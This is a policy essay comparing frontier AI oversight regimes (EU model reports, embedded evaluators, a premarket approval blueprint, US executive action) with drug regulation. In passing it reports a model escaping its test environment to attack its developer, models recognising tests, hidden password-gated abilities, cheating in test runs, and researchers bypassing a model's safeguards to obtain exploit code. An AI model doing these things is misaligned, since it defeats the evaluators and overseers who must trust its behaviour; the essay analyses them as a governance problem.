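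- Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, reports that a new safety governance framework, published in September, extends to AI agents and open-source models.

The legislature's plans for both 2025 and 2026 include a general AI law, but no official draft exists, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. One academic proposal, led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would license high-risk AI activities. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that the labelling of AI-generated content and rules for particular sectors have driven enforcement.

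Some Chinese developers have begun to restrict dangerous capabilities themselves. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, reports that DeepSeek has adopted stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. MiniMax found that its M4 model could link software flaws together to escape a test environment and attack the company's own systems. MiniMax removed some capabilities from the public version and offers them separately to a few Chinese research institutions. The national standard's question banks are a poor way to discover such an ability because they test a model's answers, not what it can do on a computer.

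## Europe's model reports and the assessors inside AI companies

A developer that puts an advanced AI model on the market in the European Union has to explain to a regulator why it considers the risks acceptable. It can release the model without waiting for a reply, so the EU requires a report but not premarket approval. The report's value depends largely on who produced the evidence and who checked it.

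### What goes into a model report

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that only the most capable models could cause. The Act presumes this risk when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model, and the European Commission can add models below that threshold if they are just as capable. According to CSET, the developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack.

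The Act gives little detail on how to do any of this, so the Commission had independent experts draft a Code of Practice. Nearly 1,000 participants contributed (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The Code is voluntary, but CSET notes that developers who sign it have less paperwork and more legal certainty than those who prove compliance in another way.

A developer that follows the Code first writes a framework, which sets out how it will measure each risk and how much risk it will accept. Then it writes a Safety and Security Model Report for each new model, which includes:

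- a description of the model and how it behaves;
- the developer's reasons for going ahead, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold;
- the results of the risk assessment, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation;
- any reports from outside evaluators, or an explanation of why there are none.

The developer must give the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time the model goes on the market. A developer acting in good faith may send a shorter interim report by then, explaining why it is going ahead, and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 15 business days apart. A developer working at that pace could deliver the full report on one model on the day it launched the next.

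The Code also calls for independent outside evaluations, with two exceptions. A developer can skip them if the new model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already gone through the process. It can also skip them if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. The first exception sensibly spares minor updates a full review, but the developer decides which updates are minor. The second could apply often, because few organisations can do this work; METR, for instance, is now assessing both Anthropic and OpenAI.

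### What the AI Office can do after release

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties for new models since August 2026. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but it did not propose changing the enforcement date for general-purpose models.

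The office can demand documents and test a model itself or through experts it appoints, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers are considerable, but the office exercises them after people have started using the model. American drug law was stricter even in 1938, when the FDA had 60 days to object before a firm could sell. In Europe, an official who reads a worrying report on launch day can only try to undo the launch, which is impossible if the developer has published the weights.

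### When the developer sets the pass mark

Under the Code, the developer defines tiers for each systemic risk, mainly by what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The developer adds a safety margin and uses its own criteria to decide whether the risk is acceptable. METR (2025) has published a free template for such a framework, with a section for estimating when the developer's models will reach higher tiers.

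Suppose two developers test whether their models can break into the same simulated company network, and both models succeed in 12 attempts out of 100. The first developer has set its dangerous tier at 20 per cent and subtracts a 10-point safety margin. Its model exceeds the resulting limit of 10 per cent, so it needs stronger safeguards before release. The second developer has set its tier at 30 per cent with the same margin, so its model is well below the limit of 20 per cent. Both developers can report measurable tiers and a safety margin to the AI Office, but their limits differ even though the models are equally dangerous.

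The Code makes it harder for a developer to change its thresholds after seeing a model's test results. The developer must settle its framework at least two weeks before release, then send it to the AI Office within five business days. But it may revise the framework before the next model, much as Anthropic reworded its higher threshold for biological weapons in 2026.

The Code's drafters considered numerical performance indicators but chose fuller reporting instead. A good argument for that choice is that developers know how they trained a model, which prompts and tools bring out its abilities, and what they plan to build next. An official test can also become outdated within months, as the virology questions did once every new model beat the experts.

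That argument supports letting developers propose the tests, but it is a much weaker reason to let them decide how much risk is acceptable, because someone can know a model well without knowing how much danger the public should bear. Drug sponsors know their molecules better than the FDA does, and the agency still decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

Even a developer's own criterion can be hard to apply. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered the danger that AI could automate AI research, for which the company's framework sets an early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold". Specialists with access to the company's private evidence could not settle whether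 the models had crossed it, whereas in the heart trial nobody could dispute whether 166 deaths were fewer than 167.

### Arguing for safety instead of passing a test

In a safety case, the developer states a claim about a system in a particular setting, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each one, without relying on a single fixed endpoint. A reviewer then looks for weak evidence and for gaps between the claims.

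For example, a developer might claim that fewer than one in 500 would-be attackers will get serious help with a biological weapon from its chatbot. It argues that its filter stops 99 per cent of them and that staff who monitor accounts catch 90 per cent of the rest in time. Together they would let through one attacker in 1,000, but only if the defences fail independently. If attackers can fool both the filter and the staff by disguising the project as vaccine research, nearly one in 100 could get through. A fixed test of the filter would give a score of 99 per cent without checking whether the defences fail independently. In a safety case, the developer has to defend that assumption, and the reviewer can ask for an experiment that tests it.

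This flexibility suits models that change every few weeks, but it also lets a developer start from the conclusion it wants and choose claims it can support. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects more fundamentally that the science of losing control of AI is too new for this kind of checking. Cotra finds companies' safety claims "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove, and thinks no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Cotra would rather have outsiders investigate those questions themselves and publish as much of the evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge both the company and the evaluator.

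Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues instead in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that assessors should verify or falsify specific safety claims, as auditors do in other industries. A regulator that must say yes or no will eventually need a claim to rule on. But Cotra's approach is better for now, because a regulator that starts with the companies' existing claims may never learn about risks those claims leave out.

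In an early review of this kind of argument, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by sabotage. METR accepted the conclusion but found several of the supporting claims weak, and it worried that the model's ability to recognise tests had undermined the evidence on its behaviour. It added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence a premarket reviewer would not have had.

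OpenAI adopted safety cases in November 2026. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, a model must now pass one review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release. OpenAI's own people decide whether a safety case is good enough.

### Why assessors moved in

Outside evaluators used to receive a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this access comes too late and is too limited. A model can do serious damage inside the company before anyone outside has used it. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model. Finally, a model can distort the results if it recognizes that it is being tested.

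Outside evaluators who review a company's documents also depend on its honesty. For a 2025 review, Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal documents, written answers and interviews with key staff. METR still had to take many answers on trust, and warned that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to manipulate the review.

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that METR staff had begun working inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors. It therefore wants outsiders to see the evidence and report their conclusions. SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture are also evaluating the company. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Transluce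 and Goodfire as assessors.

The terms differ a good deal:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and duration | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Agreed parts of training, testing and internal use | A handful of models, selected evaluations and records |
| What the company may redact | Some sensitive information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
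| Further limit on publication | No company veto | Staff statements need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | Nothing on models that only OpenAI uses |

METR's job at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies activity inside neural networks, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will publish some findings.

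Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that OpenAI has not kept Sam Altman's September promise of employee-level access. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the non-profit research laboratory Transluce, describes Transluce's own access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves each Transluce staff member and decides on every request for more access. In return, Transluce may publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

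The ban on publishing results about internal models matters more than the short duration. Apollo's first reason for putting assessors inside companies was the danger from models that nobody outside the company can use, and the public will learn nothing about those models from Transluce's report.

### What redaction leaves

The arrangement at Anthropic had its first large test of redaction within three weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

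Under its older terms, Anthropic could veto a whole report, but it redacted less. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, record that the company removed nothing from their review, which they based only on Anthropic's internal risk report. Assessors who see more secrets have more to leave out, so a heavily redacted report can rest on better evidence than an unredacted one.

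METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These disclosures prevent a company from concealing its redactions. Readers still cannot check METR's reasoning, which matters here because METR thought much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

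Drug companies have trade secrets too, but the FDA sees everything. No regulator has equivalent access under the AI arrangements. Transluce's unredacted report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can question OpenAI's managers but is not a public authority. In Europe, signatories of the Code must give the AI Office their model reports unredacted unless national security law forbids it. If the office also received the assessors' unredacted findings, a company could keep its secrets from the public while a regulator still saw the full findings.

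### Who pays, and who can end the arrangement

Transluce takes no payment for the OpenAI pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 6 per cent of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32 per cent from those of Anthropic employees, all as donations without conditions. Transluce took nothing from the companies themselves that year. Over a third of its revenue therefore came from people with a stake in the industry it evaluates, and most of that came from staff at a competitor of the company it is now assessing.

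Goodfire has a different conflict of interest, because an assessor that might sell itself to the company it assesses has a reason to stay on good terms with that company. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

Anthropic says its evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not, arguing that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

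METR published its disagreement over the early-warning threshold, which is some evidence that friendship has not silenced it. The point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic invited METR and can withdraw the invitation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, has compared the arrangement to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove those supervisors.

### Auditors by 31 December

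The White House has since given six companies a deadline for bringing in outsiders. In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. The accord had no dates. In December the companies agreed to some, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports:

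| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor and publish a dated plan for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls, and try to convene independent board members to check compliance |

There is no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company can meet the December deadline by signing an audit contract. The auditor may also have little to audit against at first, because each company writes its own minimum standards, and these are not due until a month later.

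### The checks a drug sponsor faces

Drug sponsors also produce most of the evidence about their own products, but they do so under checks that AI developers mostly escape:

| Check | Drug sponsor in the United States | AI developer in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint on record beforehand | Public registration for most trials after Phase I | The AI Office receives the developer's risk tiers |
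| Raw data | The FDA receives records for each patient | The AI Office receives a few samples per evaluation and can ask for more |
| Inspection | FDA staff visit trial sites | The AI Office can demand access; some companies host assessors by agreement |
| Penalty for false evidence | Rejection, a ban on investigators, or prison | Fines in the EU, none under the White House accord |
| Release without a decision | Illegal | Legal |

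The difference in raw data is larger than it may appear. If a model cheated in 1 per cent of its test runs, five random samples would include a case of cheating only about 5 per cent of the time. The AI Office would need about 300 samples for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. It has the power to ask for that many, but it would need a reason to suspect something and enough staff to read the samples.

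Public registration would be the easiest check to copy. A developer could publish its tests, pass marks and planned elicitation effort before testing, while keeping the questions secret. Outsiders could then see whether it had dropped a test or changed a pass mark, as they can with a drug trial.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has proposed a way to get evidence from people whom developers do not pay. Its plan concerns a June 2026 executive order under which American agencies use a classified test to identify models with advanced hacking abilities. The federation's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake.

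The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for income, and they already have secure buildings and technical staff. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also wants the national standards institute to publish the criteria for choosing "trusted partners", the organisations that get early access to the most capable models.

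These centres would be far more independent of AI companies than an assessor a company invites, but less independent of the government, because they already work for the agencies whose standards they would check. This matters less if the main worry is that a developer will understate a danger than if it is that officials will exaggerate one to hold back a product.

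## The Certified Safe blueprint and the dispute over delay

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) describes a regulator that could stop the release of an AI model, which none of the assessors now working inside AI companies can do. Cole Salvador, then a Harvard undergraduate, based the design mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft.

The blueprint covers any model that a developer plans to train with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold no model was known to have crossed when Salvador wrote. The regulator, a hypothetical Federal AI Administration, could also require approval for slightly smaller projects with unusual designs. It would have to approve each project twice. The first approval would come before training, because a thief can steal a model as soon as it exists.

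| | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Developer submits | Design and data, training schedule, capability forecasts, safety measures, data-centre security | Test results and an argument for each requirement |
| Regulator checks | Whether the forecasts are credible and the protections are in place | Results and arguments, by repeating some tests, running its own and inspecting sites |
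| Developer receives | Permission to train | A "deployment card" listing the permitted uses, and instructions for monitoring |

For most projects, a board of agency officials and independent machine-learning experts makes both decisions.

### One model, from plan to release

Suppose a developer plans a four-month training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It consults the regulator while it is still designing the model, then applies for permission to train. One of its forecasts is that, in a test, the model will break into a simulated company network in 8 per cent of attempts two-thirds of the way through training and 12 per cent at the end, give or take 3 percentage points. The board finds the forecast reasonable, checks that the data centre could resist the thieves such a model might attract, and lets training begin.

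At the two-thirds mark the model succeeds in 20 per cent of attempts. The developer must raise its forecast and strengthen its security to match. The board could also pause the run if it would not have authorised a model with the new forecast. Developers therefore have a reason to forecast accurately, since a low forecast risks a pause and a high one means paying for security they don't need.

Meanwhile the regulator drafts the "certification basis", a list of requirements for deployment, and the developer plans an experiment for each. One requirement is that the model, with its safeguards on, succeeds in no more than 5 per cent of break-in attempts. After training, the developer runs 400 attempts with the tools its customers would have and reports 12 successes, or 3 per cent. The regulator, which has full access to the model, repeats a sample of the experiments without announcing which ones.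 It gets 9 successes in 100 attempts. If the true rate were 3 per cent, a result at least that high would occur less than once in 200 times.

The board cannot confirm that the model meets the requirement, so it can ask for more evidence. The developer could also retrain the model, but would have to repeat many of the tests. The developer instead applies for a narrower release, to vetted security companies only, where this requirement does not apply. The board agrees, and any other release of the model is now illegal.

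The certificate does not expire. The developer and the regulator periodically repeat the tests with the newest tools, the developer reports incidents, and inspectors visit. If a new tool doubles the model's success rate, the regulator can suspend or revoke the certificate.

### Requirements written while the model trains

Salvador wants each requirement to be specific and testable, like the FAA's rule that an aircraft's emergency lights must work for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. The FAA adds "special conditions" for unusual aircraft, and the Airbus A380 had 32 of them. Salvador does not provide a list of requirements for AI, and suggests that early versions may have to rely more on broad principles.

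The readiness standard is therefore only partly a fixed endpoint. The developer knows the requirements before the final tests, but the regulator can change them from one model to the next. The regulator also writes them, in consultation with the developer, while both can see the model's scores. This lets the regulator add a requirement when an unexpected ability appears, but it could also relax one that the model is about to miss. To prevent requirements from being relaxed, the regulator could set the pass marks for known dangers when it authorises training, and afterwards only add to them or tighten them. The board would still have some discretion, because it conducts a final "holistic" review even after a model has met every requirement.

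Salvador thinks that writing the list may be the most threatening problem for premarket approval of AI. Officials may overlook a danger that has never occurred, and safeguards that pass their tests separately may fail together. He proposes public comment and commissioned studies of new risks, but thinks the list is unlikely to work without much more research.

Salvador is nearly as cautious about the experiments. The regulator can build up a private set of tests and accept a structured argument where no single test is enough, but he still considers the reliability of testing a serious obstacle. By repeating a developer's test, the regulator can catch a false report, as in the example, but if the model recognises the test, both get the same misleading result.

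### Cheating, cheap models and slow officials

A developer might certify one model and release another, or secretly use an uncertified model inside the company. Salvador compares this with Volkswagen, which fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that cut emissions during laboratory tests but not on the road. A developer could similarly train a model to hide an ability unless the user enters a password. Salvador proposes hardware that records how a developer trained its model, identifiers for certified models, and protection and rewards for whistleblowers. The Volkswagen case is a good precedent for relying on whistleblowers, since an employee told regulators about the devices against orders. Internal use of uncertified models remains hard to detect, because copying a finished model leaves much less evidence than training one.

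Compute is a convenient way to screen out safe models early, since a developer can estimate it before training. But the screen gets worse over time. Salvador cites a projection that training a model with the capabilities implied by the threshold, which cost more than $150 million in 2024, would cost $1 million by 2028. The regulator would want to raise the threshold to limit its workload and lower it to catch efficient but dangerous models. Salvador suggests several thresholds, with lighter duties at the lower ones. That would reduce the workload, but a dangerous model could still fall below the threshold for full review.

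To limit delay, the regulator and the developer would plan the final tests during training and reuse standard methods. Salvador points out that the FDA's median review time fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. But Castro writes in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* that the FAA's safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years.

Salvador expected each developer to release a new generation every one to two years. Anthropic has since released some models only weeks apart. If each had needed a three-month review after training, its successor could have been ready before the review ended.

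### Which side must prove its case

The AI Now Institute takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency, but it considers the burden of proof one of the FDA's main lessons. Under American law, people harmed by an AI system, or journalists and agencies acting for them, usually have to show after release that something went wrong. These agencies are small compared with the FDA. The Federal Trade Commission, which does much of the enforcement against AI companies, had a budget of $430 million in 2023, while the FDA had $7.2 billion in 2024. Premarket review would require evidence from the company, which has the money and the best access to the product.

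The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor, because the side that carries it will lose. If no reliable test exists, a company that must prove its model "safe" cannot release it. The burden is fairer when the company has to prove something definite, such as a limit on how often the model breaks into a test network.

The institute also criticises Salvador's 10²⁶ threshold because danger depends on how people use a system as well as on its size. It wants companies to prove that their products work, whereas Salvador's requirements concern only safety and security. Without evidence of benefit, his board could not tell how much the public loses when approval is delayed.

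### The people who die waiting

A regulator can harm people by approving a bad product or by holding back a good one. Reporters can find the victims of a bad approval, but patients who die waiting for a drug die of the disease they already had, and nobody can say which of them an earlier approval would have saved. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution* asks how many people died yesterday waiting for a new drug that will start saving lives tomorrow.

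Officials have reason to fear wrongly approving a product more than wrongly delaying one. Econlib quotes Alexander Schmidt, a former head of the FDA, who complained that Congress had held too many hearings criticising approvals for the agency to count. William Wardell, a pharmacologist, wrote that regulators naturally lean towards caution because a new drug can go from a few thousand trial patients to millions of people within a year. Schmidt had also said that some drugs were held to ransom over doubts about how doctors would use them. A regulator would have the same doubts about how people would use every general-purpose AI model.

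Suppose a new AI model helps doctors diagnose diseases earlier and would save 100 more lives a month than the one it replaces. A six-month review would then result in 600 more deaths. To justify that delay, the review would need about a 1 per cent chance of preventing a disaster that kills 60,000 people. The approval rule in Henry and Ottaviani's model already counts the lost benefit, but an official who is blamed only for disasters will set the standard for approval too high.

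### What the beta-blocker delay cost

Critics most often cite beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart and lower blood pressure. The essay *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* responds to a White House adviser's comparison of AI with drugs. It states that the FDA approved propranolol in 1968, three years after Europe, and took until 1978 to approve it for high blood pressure and chest pain. For other beta-blockers, the FDA ordered long animal studies to investigate a suspected risk. According to Econlib, critics objected that the drugs could save at least 10,000 lives a year.

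The Cato Institute's *Cato Handbook for Congress* reports an estimate by Louis Lasagna of Tufts University that 119,000 Americans died because of a seven-year delay to one group of drugs, or 17,000 a year. The essay's figure for FDA delays in general, "tens of thousands per decade", is much lower.

Later research supports a real benefit but not a precise death toll, and the benefit depends on the patient:

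- After a heart attack, the drugs save lives. UCSF's *Wider use of beta-blockers after heart attacks could save thousands of lives* (2000) reports a projection that wider prescribing would prevent more than 4,000 deaths over 20 years.
- For high blood pressure in older people, a large 1992 British trial found little protection against strokes and none against heart attacks and similar events, according to *Hypertension, the changing pattern of drug usage*.
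- In heart failure, 12.8 per cent of patients on beta-blockers died, compared with 17.8 per cent of the others, in the trials pooled by *Beta-blockers for the prevention of sudden cardiac death in heart failure patients*. This was not one of the uses in the original dispute.

More recently, a registry of 44,708 people with heart disease or at risk of it showed no difference in heart attacks, strokes or cardiovascular deaths between those who took beta blockers and those who did not (HeraldNet's *Beta blocker drugs popular but probably overused, study says*). But the study was not randomized, and the patients had other treatments that did not exist in the 1970s.

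The large estimates also depend on how quickly doctors would have used the drugs. The projection from 2000 shows that many heart-attack patients were still not getting beta-blockers decades after the first approval. From 1968, American doctors could also prescribe propranolol for uses the FDA had not yet approved. One version of the 10,000 figure, from 1978, was for a different beta-blocker, practolol, whose maker had already withdrawn the tablets from general use in Britain because they had damaged some patients' eyes. The delay probably cost thousands of lives, but the evidence is too weak to establish a figure like 119,000.

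Other estimates have similar weaknesses. The Cato Institute notes that 25,000 Americans died of kidney cancer while the FDA spent three and a half years on the drug interleukin-2. That figure includes every death from the disease. If the drug would have saved one patient in twenty, the delay caused 1,250 of those deaths. *The importance of greater speed in drug development for advanced malignancies* calculates that a typical cancer drug in its sample could have saved about a million years of life worldwide between discovery and approval, but says the real loss was substantially lower because many patients would not have received the drug. The median time from discovery to approval was 12 years, and FDA review takes less than one year, so faster review could prevent only a small part of the loss.

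Some drugs may never have reached patients. A 1985 article from the Cato Institute reports that the FDA approved an average of 50 innovative drugs a year in the late 1950s, but later only 17 a year. According to *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, the economist Sam Peltzman concluded in 1973 that the 1962 law had slowed new drugs without measurably improving safety. The drop in approvals does not show how many of the missing drugs would have worked, and Congress had passed the law partly to stop useless ones. Still, an approval law for AI could also keep some models from being built, a loss that would be hard to see.

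### Small firms and foreign rivals

A large company can pay for lawyers and survive a delay that would ruin a start-up. The AI Now Institute, which favours strong rules, agrees that the FDA's requirements have hindered competition between drug companies. Salvador thinks the problem is easy to solve for AI, because few small firms can afford to train such large models and the government could subsidise those that do.

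That depends on keeping the threshold up to date. A $10 million application would add 5 per cent to the cost of a $200 million training run. If the threshold never moves and a $1 million run eventually crosses it, the application would cost ten times as much as the training.

Castro argues that an American approval requirement would burden American firms while foreign developers kept publishing comparable models. The objection is strong when the foreign model is about as good and anyone can download it. Salvador shares the concern about America's lead, but his first approval also protects that lead by guarding against theft, which would let a foreign government catch up at once.

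Castro also warns that officials could hold up a company's models because of an unrelated political quarrel. They could do this more easily under Salvador's holistic review than under fixed pass marks. Castro and the essay add that AI models produce speech, which American law rarely lets the government approve in advance. A test of hacking ability would be less of a problem in this respect than China's tests of political answers.

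### When a delay is worth its cost

Thalidomide is the standard reply to the beta-blocker story. The Cato Institute (2024) calls Frances Kelsey's heroism a myth because she held up the drug only because the company's file had gaps. Her reason for the delay is a good argument for putting the burden of proof on the company. The law let Kelsey wait for evidence the company did not have, so she did not need to foresee birth defects.

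Approval can also increase use. The AI Now Institute observes that people travel to the United States for drugs because they trust the testing, and doctors and insurers add a further check by refusing products they think do not help. A hospital might likewise adopt an approved AI model sooner than an unapproved one. The argument is weaker for ordinary chatbots, which millions of people use without approval.

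Delay also does less harm if few models need approval. Under Salvador's design, existing models stay available during a review, so the public loses only the improvement the new model would bring. The essay's warning that approval would put all of AI's benefits "behind a bureaucratic gate" does not apply to a law this narrow.

A deadline for the regulator's decision would limit the delay further. Before 1962, according to Peltzman (1973), the FDA had at most 180 days to block a drug, and if it did nothing the firm could sell the drug. Salvador holds the developer to a schedule but sets no such deadline for the regulator. If a missed deadline meant automatic release, a developer could get its model released by answering questions slowly, so time the regulator spent waiting for documents would have to be excluded.

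The drug comparison is weakest on who bears the risk. In 1988 more than 1,000 AIDS patients and activists protested outside the FDA to demand experimental treatments, and the patients were asking to risk their own lives. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* cites a calculation that for pancreatic cancer, the best limit on the chance of approving a useless drug is about 24 to 28 per cent, instead of the usual 2.5. A limit that high is reasonable for dying patients who choose the drug themselves. If an AI model helps someone start an epidemic or shut down a power grid, most of the victims will have had no say and may never have used the model.

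Early access for a limited group could reduce the harm from waiting without exposing everyone to the risks of early release. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* accepts that people who defend computer systems should get powerful new models first. A regulator could authorise the same thing through Salvador's deployment card, but it would then also decide when everyone else gets access. The essay would leave that decision to the developer.

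## The United States in 2026: pre-release review by executive action

In June 2026 the American government forced two of Anthropic's models offline and delayed the launch of one of OpenAI's, although no law required approval for any of them. The Trump administration had entered office promising not to interfere with the industry, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). It began to change its approach in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company withheld it from wide release.

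### From "just like an FDA drug" to a voluntary order

Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department agreed in early May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their powerful models. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said in an interview quoted by Fortune (2026) that the administration was studying an order under which models that might create vulnerabilities would be released only once "proven safe — just like an FDA drug".

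Some other officials favoured giving the government first access to new models without the power to block their release, according to New York Times reporting cited in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Their version prevailed. President Trump had been due to sign an order on 21 May but postponed the ceremony that day because he "didn't like certain aspects of it", according to Görgen's *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (2026). Kahn's *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had lobbied against the draft.

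Trump signed a revised order, number 14409, on 2 June. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that the order cut the review period from 90 days to 30. Sacks praised it for ruling out an "FDA for AI".

### How Order 14409 works

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the order in full. It covers models only for their cyber abilities, so a model that could design a virus but could not hack would fall outside it. The review has four steps:

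1. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified benchmark and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building meets the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before any outside partner receives it.
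4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", which get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order sets no time limit for the fourth step and no condition for general release, so the 30-day limit covers only part of the wait. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 spent 12 days with partners. A full 30-day review followed by the same period with partners would take 42 days, nearly as long as the longest recent gap between Anthropic's releases.

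Every step is voluntary. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limits only what officials may do under that section, and a later section leaves all their other legal powers intact. The order also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so a developer could not sue if the government broke its promise to keep the steps voluntary.

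The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists finding vulnerabilities earlier as a possible benefit. It also lists gaps: a major developer could decline to take part, and 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The order does not define a covered model.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. The public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, and a small number of partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer, for defensive security work. According to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published in Dawn, a person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

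Three days later, on a Friday evening, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. The letter required the company to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to one, whether abroad or in the United States. Americans could still lawfully use Fable 5, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

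| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Open to the public | Open to selected partners |
| 12 June | Off for all users | Off for all users |
| 26 June | Still off | Allowed for certain trusted partners |
| 30 June | Controls withdrawn | Controls withdrawn |
| 1 July | Available worldwide | Available to a set of American organisations |

Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. The letter did not describe the technical evidence. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

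Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to get the controls lifted. The company says it blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick withdrew the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). He kept the right to reimpose them if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

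### How bad was the bypass?

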